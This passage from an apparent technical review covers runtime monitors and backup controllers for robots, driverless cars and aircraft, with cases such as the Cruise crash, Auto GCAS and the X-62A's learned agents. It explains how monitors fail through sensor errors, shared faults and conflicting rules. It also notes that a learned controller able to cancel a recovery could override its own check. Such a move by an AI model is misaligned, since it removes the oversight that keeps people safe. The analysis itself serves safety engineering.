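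To guarantee safety, engineers still need an upper limit, not just an average, for the time from sensor reading to braking. Shivakumar and colleagues describe their monitor's response as "near instantaneous" but give no worst-case time. Jäger and colleagues measured their monitor's checks at 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. At 2 metres per second, the cart would travel only about 8 millimetres during the slowest measured check. But the longest measured time is not a proven limit, because a heavier load on the shared memory could make a check take longer.

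## Where the monitor's assumptions fail

A monitor can apply its rule correctly and on time, and the robot can still cause harm. The sensors may be wrong, the plant may have changed, the rule may not cover that harm, or the backup controller may make the situation worse.

### Errors in measured distance

Desai and colleagues assume that SOTER's state estimators are trustworthy and accurate within known bounds. But many robots use neural networks to locate people and obstacles in camera images, and training a network does not produce a bound on its error.

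Suppose the cart drives at a wall at 2 metres per second, and its monitor brakes when the measured distance falls to the stopping distance of 1 metre. If the measurement is 0.3 metres too long, only 0.7 metres remain and the cart hits the wall. With an error of e metres, the cart lacks e metres of braking distance, so it hits the wall at

√(2ae) = √(2 × 2 × 0.3) ≈ 1.1 metres per second.

The initial speed does not appear in this formula, so the result is the same at any speed from which the cart needs more than 0.3 metres to stop. SOTER's larger switching gap of 1.88 metres does not solve the problem either, because its proof uses the whole gap to cover the controller's worst possible commands.

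The simplest remedy is to subtract the largest possible error from every reading. The cart then brakes at a measured distance of 1.3 metres and, if the reading was correct, stops 0.3 metres short of the wall. This remedy is more restrictive in narrow spaces. A cart 0.7 metres wide has 0.25 metres to spare on each side of a 1.2-metre doorway, so a monitor that allows for an error of 0.3 metres will always stop it from passing through.

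Safety filters can use a measurement-robust control barrier function, which requires the command to be safe for every state consistent with the measurement. If h is the cart's measured margin, the limit on its acceleration becomes

u ≤ a(α(h − e)/v − 1).

With h = 1 metre, v = 2 metres per second and α = 1, an error of up to 0.3 metres changes the limit from −1 to −1.3 metres per second squared. If a new reading suddenly puts h below 0.3 metres, the formula requires harder braking than the cart can deliver. Full braking is still safe if the true margin is positive, but the engineer has to program that response separately. Lin and colleagues note that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist if the error bound is too large. Newer versions do not need a fixed bound in advance, but it is still hard to construct a suitable function and to show that some command always satisfies it.

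### Sensors with a safety rating

Engineers can buy sensors whose reliability an outside body has assessed. For example, Sonair's ADAR One, which detects people and obstacles by ultrasound, is certified for SIL 2 and PL d applications (Wessling, *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*, 2026). Both grades require fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous operation.

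Sonair gives the sensor's range as up to 4 metres and its response time as 112 milliseconds. If SOTER's rule has to allow for that extra delay, its look-ahead grows from 0.2 to 0.312 seconds, and the cart must switch to its backup at 2.44 metres instead of 1.88. The sensor's range is more than enough for that if the obstacle is a wall, but a person walking towards the cart at 1.6 metres per second could cover another 2.6 metres before the cart stopped. The monitor would then need to detect the person about 5 metres away, which is beyond the sensor's range, so the cart would have to slow to about 1.5 metres per second.

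The shape of the monitored area matters too. A laser scanner that measures in one horizontal plane near the floor can miss a table top at the height of the cart's load. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes a camera from the manufacturer Sick that monitors a three-dimensional space by timing reflected light. Its grade, PL c, allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours.

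These grades cover faults in the sensor under its specified operating conditions. They do not guarantee that it will detect every object, and a sensor that detects only presence cannot tell a person from a cardboard box, so the cart has to stop for both. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, note that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much, which makes learned person detection attractive. Certified products of this kind exist at lower grades. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a SIL 1 certificate for a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people near machinery. SIL 1 allows ten times as many dangerous failures per hour as SIL 2.

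### Safe sets when the state is uncertain

Subtracting an error from one distance reading is not enough if the robot also steers by its estimates. A wrong position leads to a wrong command, which changes where the robot goes next. Lin and colleagues' reachability method, which looks for the worst combination of errors and disturbances, therefore includes the error in the closed loop:

ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d),

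where π is the controller, e the estimation error and d a disturbance such as wind. The controller acts on x + e, while the plant moves from the true state x.

Lin and colleagues applied this to a simulated lunar rover that drives at 1 metre per second and tracks its position with a camera. In the dark, its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. For each state, the team computed how long the rover could drive in the dark before it might reach a state from which even perfect estimates might not prevent a crash. The rover then turned on its lights only when necessary, and the guarantee still held.

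The team also simulated 10,000 runs from each state with random errors, but this missed many of the unsafe states. A crash may require a particular sequence of errors that all push the rover the same way, and random sampling rarely produces one.

In a Simplex architecture, engineers can apply the method to the backup controller, which often relies on the same estimates as the monitor. The monitor then has to switch to the backup whenever any state consistent with the current estimate could be outside the backup's safe set. The engineers still have to find a bound on e. For an aircraft that taxis using learned vision, Lin and colleagues could prove safety only with bounds that covered at most 99.68% of the errors in a test set.

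### What statistical bounds promise

Conformal prediction turns a set of recorded errors into a bound that holds with a stated probability. The engineer runs the vision system on n new examples for which the true distance is known and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 999 examples and δ = 1%, it is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 0.3 metres, the probability that the next error exceeds 0.3 metres is at most 1%.

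This works for any neural network and any distribution of errors, but it requires the new example to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so that any order of the 1,000 examples is equally likely. Installing new lighting in a warehouse, for example, breaks this assumption.

The probability is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 5% of readings come from a dim corner where the error exceeds the bound 20% of the time, and elsewhere it never does. The overall rate is 1%, but a person who works in that corner faces the 20% rate. Engineers can compute separate bounds for different conditions, but each condition then needs its own set of examples. Zheng and colleagues suggest making such bounds part of the vision system's specification.

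A failure rate of 1% per reading is high for a robot that takes ten readings a second, since it allows an excessive error every ten seconds on average. Engineers can instead record the largest error in each of 999 complete runs and apply the same method to those errors. The resulting bound holds throughout at least 99% of new runs. This requires the recorded runs to resemble future ones, but a new controller may take the robot to places where the camera sees different things.

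With n examples, conformal prediction cannot make δ smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a bound that fails once in a billion readings needs about a billion examples. The method therefore has the same statistical limit that makes very low failure rates hard to show by testing.

None of these bounds helps if the vision system misses a person, because then there is no distance to correct. One remedy is to treat space as occupied unless a sensor has measured it as free, so that the robot can stop for an object without recognising it. Zheng and colleagues also want vision systems to report "unknown" when their operating conditions do not hold, so that the monitor can slow the robot down. A network that confidently but wrongly reports an empty corridor would not trigger this response.

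### Faults shared with the controller

If the monitor and the unverified controller use the same distance estimate, one error can make both fail. The controller steers toward a wall that the vision system missed, and the monitor approves the command because it has no record of the wall either. The two crashes of the Delft racing drone began with a wrong state estimate. A monitor using that estimate would have checked whether the drone was safe in a position it was not in.

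In a common-cause failure, one condition, such as thick dust, makes two sensors fail together. Because of such failures, a second sensor reduces the risk by much less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. If they fail independently, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million encounters. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, both miss it about once in 200,000 encounters, or 500 times as often.

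The best remedy is to give the monitor a sensor that works on a different physical principle and that the controller does not use. All About Industries quotes the manufacturer of ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor, as saying that it checks the space around a robot independently of cameras, AI systems and motion controllers. Engineers still have to look for less obvious connections between the monitor and the controller. Their sensors may share a power supply or a bracket that a collision can bend, and both may rely on the same incorrect map.

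The monitor can use the shorter of two distance readings, so that either sensor alone can stop the robot. This causes more unnecessary stops. If each sensor causes one false alarm per 100 hours, the robot will stop unnecessarily about twice as often as with one sensor.

### Changes in the plant

The table shows how some ordinary changes affect the cart, whose modelled stopping distance from 2 metres per second is 1 metre.

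| Change | Available braking | Distance needed | Impact speed if braking starts at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m/s² | 1.00 m | 0 |
| Worn brakes that engage 0.1 s late | 2.00 m/s² | 1.20 m | 0.89 m/s |
| Wet floor | 1.50 m/s² | 1.33 m | 1.00 m/s |
| Downhill slope of 3 degrees | 1.49 m/s² | 1.35 m | 1.01 m/s |
| Load equal to half the cart's weight | 1.33 m/s² | 1.50 m | 1.15 m/s |

The last row assumes that the brakes, rather than the tyres' grip, limit how quickly the cart can stop. Wind can also affect how quickly a drone stops. If a drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared in still air and a tailwind accelerates it forward at 1, it slows at only 3. Its stopping distance from 6 metres per second grows from 4.5 to 6 metres.

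Engineers can prove safety for a range of such conditions, and they can also check the model while the robot runs, as ModelPlex's motion check does. If the cart slows less than expected, the software can calculate with a weaker braking value from then on and reduce the permitted speed.

The monitor may not notice the change early enough. Suppose the speed sensor is accurate to 0.02 metres per second. Over 0.1 seconds, the measured deceleration can be wrong by 0.4 metres per second squared, so the monitor can barely distinguish normal braking from braking on a wet floor. After half a second, the possible error falls to 0.08 metres per second squared, but by then a cart braking on a wet floor has travelled 0.81 metres. That is too late if the cart began to brake 1 metre from the wall.

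Gentle stops before the emergency do not help much either. A cart can slow at 0.5 metres per second squared equally well on a dry floor and a wet one, and the difference appears only near the limit of the tyres' grip. A hard test stop in a clear area at the start of each shift detects worn brakes but not a puddle further along the route, so the proof still has to allow for any change that could occur between tests.

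### Harms outside the physical state

The monitor can enforce only rules that engineers have written in terms of quantities the robot can measure. If a hospital robot hands a patient a cup of the wrong tablets, its arm moves just as it would with the right ones, so the monitor cannot detect the mistake using limits on position, speed or force.

Engineers can add information to the state. A small program could let the gripper open only if the code on the cup matches the prescription linked to the patient's wristband. This would catch a swapped cup, but not a cup that the pharmacy had filled wrongly or a prescription that ignored a newly discovered allergy. To catch each further harm, someone has to anticipate it and add another variable with a reliable source for its value.

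Zheng and colleagues propose that robots keep a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, their properties and the relations between them. Monitors could check this record against rules about medicines and patients. They warn that sensor noise and recognition errors carry over into the record, and the link between observations and concepts is often incomplete in open environments. A monitor could thus prove that the recorded medicine is the right one while the patient receives a different one.

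Even with a perfect record, the usual backup does not fit this case. The cart's monitor can wait until the last moment at which braking still works, but no command to the robot can undo a swallowed tablet. Withholding the tablets is not always safe either, because the patient may need them urgently.

When the monitor cannot judge the consequences of an action, the robot can ask a nurse to decide. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) notes in *Physical AI Safety* that a physically safe action can still be unauthorised. Engineers can treat permission as a separate condition for opening the gripper. The monitor can enforce this condition, but it depends on the nurse to judge whether the tablets are right.

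### Backups that cannot simply stop

For a wheeled robot on level ground, stopping is usually a good backup because the robot can remain at rest indefinitely. Other machines have to keep moving. Hobbs and colleagues give as examples a fixed-wing aircraft that flies in circles and a spacecraft that enters a safe orbit. They point out that a small disturbance can push a machine off such a path, so engineers should also prove that the backup brings it back. An aircraft's circle is safe only while the fuel lasts, so the state has to include fuel.

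A walking robot needs working motors to stay upright. In a simple model with the centre of mass at a constant height z, a robot moving forward at speed v can come to rest by placing a foot at a distance

v√(z/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With z = 1 metre and v = 1 metre per second, the distance is 32 centimetres. If the leg can reach only 50 centimetres ahead, one step is enough at speeds up to about 1.6 metres per second.

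That step requires power, balance sensors and a functioning computer, so an emergency stop that cuts the power removes the backup just when the robot needs it. If the centre of mass of a 100-kilogram robot then drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 785 joules, which is about the robot's kinetic energy at 4 metres per second. Engineers can design a controlled way to kneel or sit, and keep enough separate battery power to complete it. If the robot cannot avoid falling, it can try to fall away from people, as Zhang and colleagues' humanoid filter does.

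Even robots that can stand still may be unable to stop safely in the middle of a task. For example, if an arm freezes while pouring hot liquid, the liquid keeps flowing. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing robots by interrupting them at random points in an action and comparing what they do with an approved plan for ending that action.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a fallback manoeuvre by a driverless taxi injured somebody in traffic. The taxi was operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. It was not a Simplex system with a proved backup, but its software had to make the same kind of choice between fallback actions. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

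A human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour. It ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. Almost immediately it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

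Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) attributes this manoeuvre to a subsystem that determined, after a collision, whether the car should pull out of traffic or stay where it was. The result depended on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed.

Exponent found that the software had tracked the pedestrian's position inaccurately and therefore classified the collision as a side impact. The rule was to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software treat the location as unacceptable, so the car drove on. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout the manoeuvre. The software detected them briefly but neither identified nor tracked them.

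Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The components worked as designed, but the design did not cover the situation. The collision check also relied on the same kind of object tracking that had lost the pedestrian, so the fault was partly shared.

Two simpler checks did help. Before the impact, the software no longer reliably recognised a pedestrian, but it braked because something was in the road ahead. During the manoeuvre, the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip. The software detected that the wheels were turning at different rates and stopped the car because its actual motion differed from what was expected. Koopman says the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

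The industry calls the result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to a minimum. Koopman argues that after a likely collision with a person, the car should have waited for at least a remote operator's approval before moving. Remote staff connected to the car while it was already pulling over.

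Hobbs and colleagues describe a suitable mechanism, which they call latching, that keeps a system under the backup's control until a specified release condition holds. If a car may have hit a person, the backup could keep it still until a human approves its release. This is safer than relying on the software to classify the collision correctly, but there are exceptions, such as when the car has stopped on a railway crossing.

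Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the car would have stayed still with the updated version. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its investigation in January 2025. Cruise had ceased operations by then (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025), so the update never had a long test in driverless service.

### Monitors with conflicting demands

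A robot may have several monitors, each with a correct proof, that require incompatible actions. For example, a drone's battery monitor may require it to land while another monitor rules out descending because people are standing below. SOTER requires that no two modules publish to the same topic, which prevents them from sending contradictory messages to the motors, but the drone still cannot meet both requirements.

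The usual answer is a priority rule. Shivakumar and colleagues' robots, for example, dealt with collisions before low batteries. If avoiding people comes first, the drone hovers until the ground is clear. But the battery monitor's proof assumes that the drone can start landing as soon as the monitor orders it to, so the guarantee no longer holds while the drone waits.

In the earlier battery example, the drone starts to land at 16% charge and may need 15% for the landing. If the landing site is blocked for a minute and hovering uses 1% every 12 seconds, the drone has 11% left, which may not be enough to land. The engineers can raise the threshold to 21% if they know that the site will never be blocked for more than a minute. If the wait has no limit, no threshold is high enough, and the drone needs another landing site.

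A fixed order of priority among monitors can also be wrong in a particular situation. If the collision monitor outranks the battery monitor, a drone may stay in the air to avoid brushing a bush and then fall when its battery runs out, which is usually worse. Engineers can instead rank possible outcomes by severity, but then the robot has to predict those outcomes and someone has to compare very different harms.

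Some conflicts are avoidable if one monitor checks both constraints early enough. In the earlier example of a cart with a forklift close behind, the cart could brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared without being hit. At that rate, it needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, instead of 1. A monitor that tracks both the wall and the forklift can start braking 4 metres from the wall and satisfy both constraints. Its safe set has to include the forklift's position and speed, which makes the set harder to compute. The monitor must also allow for a forklift that appears when the cart is already less than 4 metres from the wall.

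In that last case, there may be no command that satisfies both constraints, so a priority rule has to determine which one to break. How well the rule works depends on the information it uses. Cruise described its post-collision manoeuvre as meant to minimise safety risks and "other disruption". These aims can conflict when a car is blocking traffic with a person underneath it. A rule that put the person first would have kept the car still only if the software had detected her, or at least registered that she might be there.

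## What monitored aircraft and robots have shown in operation

Much of the operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from the F-16, a fighter aircraft whose human pilot corresponds to the unverified controller in the Simplex architecture. In September 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns them to the pilot once the danger has passed.

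Auto GCAS addresses accidents in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. Such accidents account for 75% of F-16 deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Older systems only sounded a warning. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may respond with the wrong manoeuvre (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, 2015).

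### When Auto GCAS takes over

The F-16's backup controller has a single manoeuvre. It rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, then pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. During flight, the monitor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this recovery now. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the recovery starts when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain in a digital map. It ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

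The height needed for a recovery depends strongly on the dive. Suppose an aircraft flies at a constant speed V and dives at an angle γ. While it rolls, it descends at V sin γ. In a pull-up at n times the force of gravity, it then loses a height of

(V²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

In a 60-degree dive at 250 metres per second, the aircraft descends 217 metres every second, and the pull-up takes another 750 metres of altitude. If the roll lasts one second, the monitor must act at least 970 metres above the ground. In a 5-degree dive at the same speed, 28 metres would be enough.

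The monitor must not act much earlier than this, because pilots often fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated the recovery's timing and their own anxiety. Engineers used the results to define a nuisance recovery as an automatic recovery that could have started 1.5 seconds or more later with the aircraft still clearing the ground.

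Earlier designs had measured nuisance by height. A margin of 1.5 seconds corresponds to 325 metres in the steep dive above and 33 metres in the shallow one. A fixed margin of 325 metres would make low flying impossible, while one of 33 metres would leave 0.15 seconds to spare in the steep dive.

### Avoiding collisions as the third priority

The designers of Auto GCAS required it to do no harm, not impede the pilot and avoid collisions, in that order of priority. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

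Under the "do no harm" principle, Auto GCAS does not start an automatic recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle, or after a failure in any subsystem it relies on. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, the software might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt any recovery.

Under the "do not impede" requirement, the system does not perform recoveries during landing, and the pilot can switch it off. The pilot can also choose a mode for low flying that has smaller buffers and therefore gives less protection.

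These exceptions make the guarantee weaker than that of a Simplex proof, which covers anything the unverified controller might do. The largest exception is that the pilot can interrupt a recovery. This makes sense for a conscious pilot who has information the software lacks. If engineers replaced the pilot with a learned controller, they would have to remove this exception, or the controller could cancel the recovery meant to stop it.

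Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in Auto GCAS. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued a manoeuvre that matched their training and two arrows on the cockpit display that converge as a recovery approaches. The researchers warn that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before, which would reduce the added safety. The interviews cannot show whether this happens in ordinary squadrons.

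### The May 2016 rescue and later saves

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost 9g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three orders to recover. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the student, who was from an allied country, returned home alive.

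The case is strong evidence because the other protections had already failed. But an unconscious pilot is easy to override, so the rescue does not show how the system would perform if a controller kept issuing opposing commands.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Its earlier count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save at that time in July 2020 (*Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*). These totals come without the number of flight hours, automatic recoveries or crashes of equipped aircraft, so they do not give a success rate.

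The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Lyons and colleagues describe this figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 test flights. If the tests were independent and typical of service, the failure rate per recovery would be below about 0.18%, with 95% confidence. But the test teams chose the dives, so they may not be typical, and a count of successful recoveries does not measure how often the system would intervene unnecessarily.

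False alarms matter because real emergencies are rare. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the software. If 600 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, they fly 120,000 hours a year in total. The system made eleven saves in about eleven years, or about one a year. If it made one unnecessary recovery per 10,000 hours, there would be about 12 false alarms for every save. One pilot told researchers during development that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

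### Extending Auto GCAS to other aircraft

The Air Force moved the technology to the F-35 in 2019, and other countries are now adding it to their F-16s. Maariv reported in December 2026 that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars (*עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*).

Taiwan's experience shows that a monitor depends on its connection to the aircraft's controls. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, the country's air force asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up installation of the automatic ground-collision avoidance system. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight-control computers, which engineers must convert to a hybrid of analogue and digital before they can install the system. The US side released new flight software for testing in July, but completion has slipped from 2026 to the end of 2028, according to the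 Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's report *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for testing experimental flight software. In early December 2022, developers loaded learned controllers, which they call agents, and let them fly the aircraft over several days. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes these flights as the move from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft. (DARPA is the US defence department's advanced research agency.)

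The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the agents flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres to build up evidence of safety before trying more aggressive ones.

One of the two things that bounded the agents was a "safety trip system". In flight testing, a safety trip disconnects the experimental software when the aircraft passes a set limit. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said its design let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems, which is the practical benefit that supporters of runtime assurance promise.

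The other was the crew of two pilots, who monitored the aircraft's systems and switched between agents but never had to take over the flying, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Officials declined to say how often the agents won.

With no takeovers in 21 flights, the takeover rate could still have been as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes the flights were identical, but the software kept changing. An agent could also have exceeded its limits with no takeover, if the trip system disconnected it and the pilot did not have to rescue the aircraft. The number of trips, and what the aircraft was doing at each one, would be better evidence of how the agents behaved and how well the limits were chosen.

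The Air Force still puts a safety pilot aboard whenever the X-62A flies autonomously. FlightGlobal reports that one was aboard in May 2024 when the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the aircraft, and that neither person touched the controls. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes a later project, Have Remy, in which a Lockheed Martin agent practised evading missiles. Students at the test pilot school helped define the threats and evaluate the agent's decisions.

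The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is also developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters. The Air Force Safety Center announced in February 2026 that the programme had entered its next phase of developmental testing. These aircraft have no room for a safety pilot, so the X-62A's record with a crew aboard does not directly apply to them.

### A learned vision system for taxiing

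In a DARPA project, Collins Aerospace worked on a problem set by Boeing and built monitors for an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. The aircraft must stay on the paved surface and should not stop on a runway unnecessarily (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*).

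Three monitors make their own estimates of the distance from the centreline. The preferred one adds up velocity measurements from satellite navigation. The second finds the painted line with conventional image processing. It corrects the satellite-based position, and takes over if satellite navigation fails or becomes less accurate than the image-based estimate. If neither works, an inertial monitor calculates the position from measured acceleration.

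The order reflects how quickly errors grow. A constant velocity error of 0.05 metres per second produces a position error of 1.5 metres after 30 seconds. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt², so 0.01 metres per second squared produces 4.5 metres in the same time. The inertial monitor is therefore useful only for short gaps.

The software uses the chosen estimate to predict where the aircraft would come to rest, then commands normal speed, slow or halt. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared and points 3 degrees away from the centreline. It needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 1.3 metres sideways in that distance. At half the speed, it needs 6.25 metres and drifts 0.33 metres. Slowing down therefore lets the aircraft continue where it would otherwise have to halt, and gives the network time to improve its estimate.

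Slowing does not help if only the inertial monitor is working. Over the next 100 metres, its error would reach half a metre at 10 metres per second but 2 metres at 5 metres per second, because the error grows with the square of the elapsed time.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. The software uses this result to decide when it can lift a slow or halt command.

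To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One network, trained only on morning images, had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. Cofer shows runs with and without the monitors. In the monitored runs, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, but Cofer gives no error rates for either condition.

The runs show that the monitors can catch a network that is clearly wrong, but not how often they would miss a subtler error or stop an aircraft that a well-trained network was steering correctly. Measuring those rates would take many runs with a good network, counting how often the aircraft left the pavement and how often the monitors stopped it unnecessarily.

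### Comparing the three systems

| | Auto GCAS | X-62A | Taxiing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified controller | Human pilot | Learned agents | Learned vision for steering |
| Extent of use | In service since 2014 | 21 flights by September 2023 | Research demonstration |
| False alarms | 1.5-second design limit, no published rate in service | No published rate | No published rate |
| Missed hazards | Designed to prevent up to 98% of past accidents | No published rate | No published rate |
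| Human backup | Pilot can interrupt | Safety pilots aboard | Not specified |
| Evidence for the monitor | 1,670 test recoveries, then service | Gradual flight testing | Proof of the decision logic |

Auto GCAS has by far the longest record, but the controller it supervises rarely needs correcting. A fleet of hundreds of F-16s has averaged about one save a year, whereas the backups in SOTER's simulated drone flights averted a potential failure about once an hour. A learned controller that regularly flies near its limits would trigger its monitor much more often than F-16 pilots trigger Auto GCAS, so even a small chance of failure per intervention would add up.

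The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen whenever someone might be in the way, since an unnecessary delay does little harm. A warehouse cart is more like lift doors, because it can stop for a cardboard box many times a day without anyone switching off its monitor.

Human backup is hard to compare because people need time to react. In the 60-degree dive described earlier, a safety pilot who took two seconds to recognise a problem would lose 434 metres. Attention and trust can also change during a long series of uneventful flights. Wang (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests with an optionally piloted aircraft and examined how changes in trust affect people's behaviour. Remote help for a driverless vehicle may come too late, as it did when Cruise's staff connected to a car that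 was already dragging a pedestrian.

The taxiing system has the most formal evidence for its monitor. The team used a formal specification to generate the logic that selects a position estimate and chooses the speed command, along with a proof that the logic is correct. They also used a tool called AGREE to check that the components' assumptions and guarantees fit together. The proof does not guarantee that any position estimate is accurate. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. For Auto GCAS they could, because a terrain map and one fixed manoeuvre address most of the danger. The taxiing monitor has to find the centreline, which is much the same problem the network solves, and it needs three other methods to do so.

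## How each approach can be certified

Even with a good proof, a robot must be certified before anyone may operate it. Certification requires more evidence where a failure could do more harm. Aviation has the most detailed procedures for both approaches. The rules for ground robots include a mature way to certify a monitor but contain much less about certifying a learned controller.

### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

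Aviation authorities usually judge airborne software against DO-178C, a guideline from the American standards body RTCA. A safety assessment gives each function an assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The failure limits in the table apply to large passenger aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Permitted failures per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must exercise |
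|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | No code-coverage requirement |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | No code-coverage requirement |

DO-178C relies on tracing requirements to lines of code, which is not possible with a neural network's weights. Developers also trace the code back to the requirements, because code that doesn't implement any requirement may do something nobody intended. They find untested code with a tool that records which parts of the program run during the tests.

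If every test of a hand-written cart controller starts far from the wall, a coverage tool reports that the braking branch has never run. A neural network has no such branch, because its program carries out much the same multiplications and additions for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. The tool would report no gaps even if nobody had tested the network near a wall.

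DO-178C still suits the program that runs the network, since that program's memory use and timing raise mostly familiar questions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to apply the usual software guidance to it, but says that graphics processors need new hardware guidance. However, even a perfectly developed program can run a network with the wrong weights, and DO-178C provides no way to show that the weights are right.

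### Bounding the controller under ASTM F3269

The alternative is to certify the parts that keep the controller within bounds. The standards organisation ASTM International first published a standard for this in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, November 2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual development evidence for functions that are hard to certify. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. Its trusted components are a monitor, a switch and one or more backup controllers, as in a Simplex system, plus an input manager that checks incoming data before the other components use it.

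The input manager matters because some useful data comes from uncertified sources. Suppose satellite navigation shows that a drone has moved 3 metres in a tenth of a second, while a separate sensor measures a speed of 5 metres per second. At that speed the drone should have moved half a metre, so the input manager rejects the position.

The trusted components must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, reports that working group members drafting the second edition understood this to mean that if the unverified controller performs a function that requires level A, the components that bound it must also meet level A. This is because nothing else can prevent the controller from causing an accident if the monitor fails.

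*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes an apparently more lenient approach for road vehicles. It pairs a learned component that performs a function rated ASIL D, the strictest level in the car industry's standard ISO 26262, with a monitor verified only to a lower level, such as ASIL B. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a D requirement between two independent parts at level B, but both parts must then meet B. If the learned component cannot meet any level, the monitor must meet D, which is the same result as under F3269.

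To comply with F3269, developers derive requirements from the standard, add them to the specification of the aircraft or subsystem, and verify them by accepted methods. The standard does not prescribe one design for every aircraft, and it leaves hardware and software integration to other processes. An aviation authority also has to accept the standard as a way of meeting its rules.

### The coverage test

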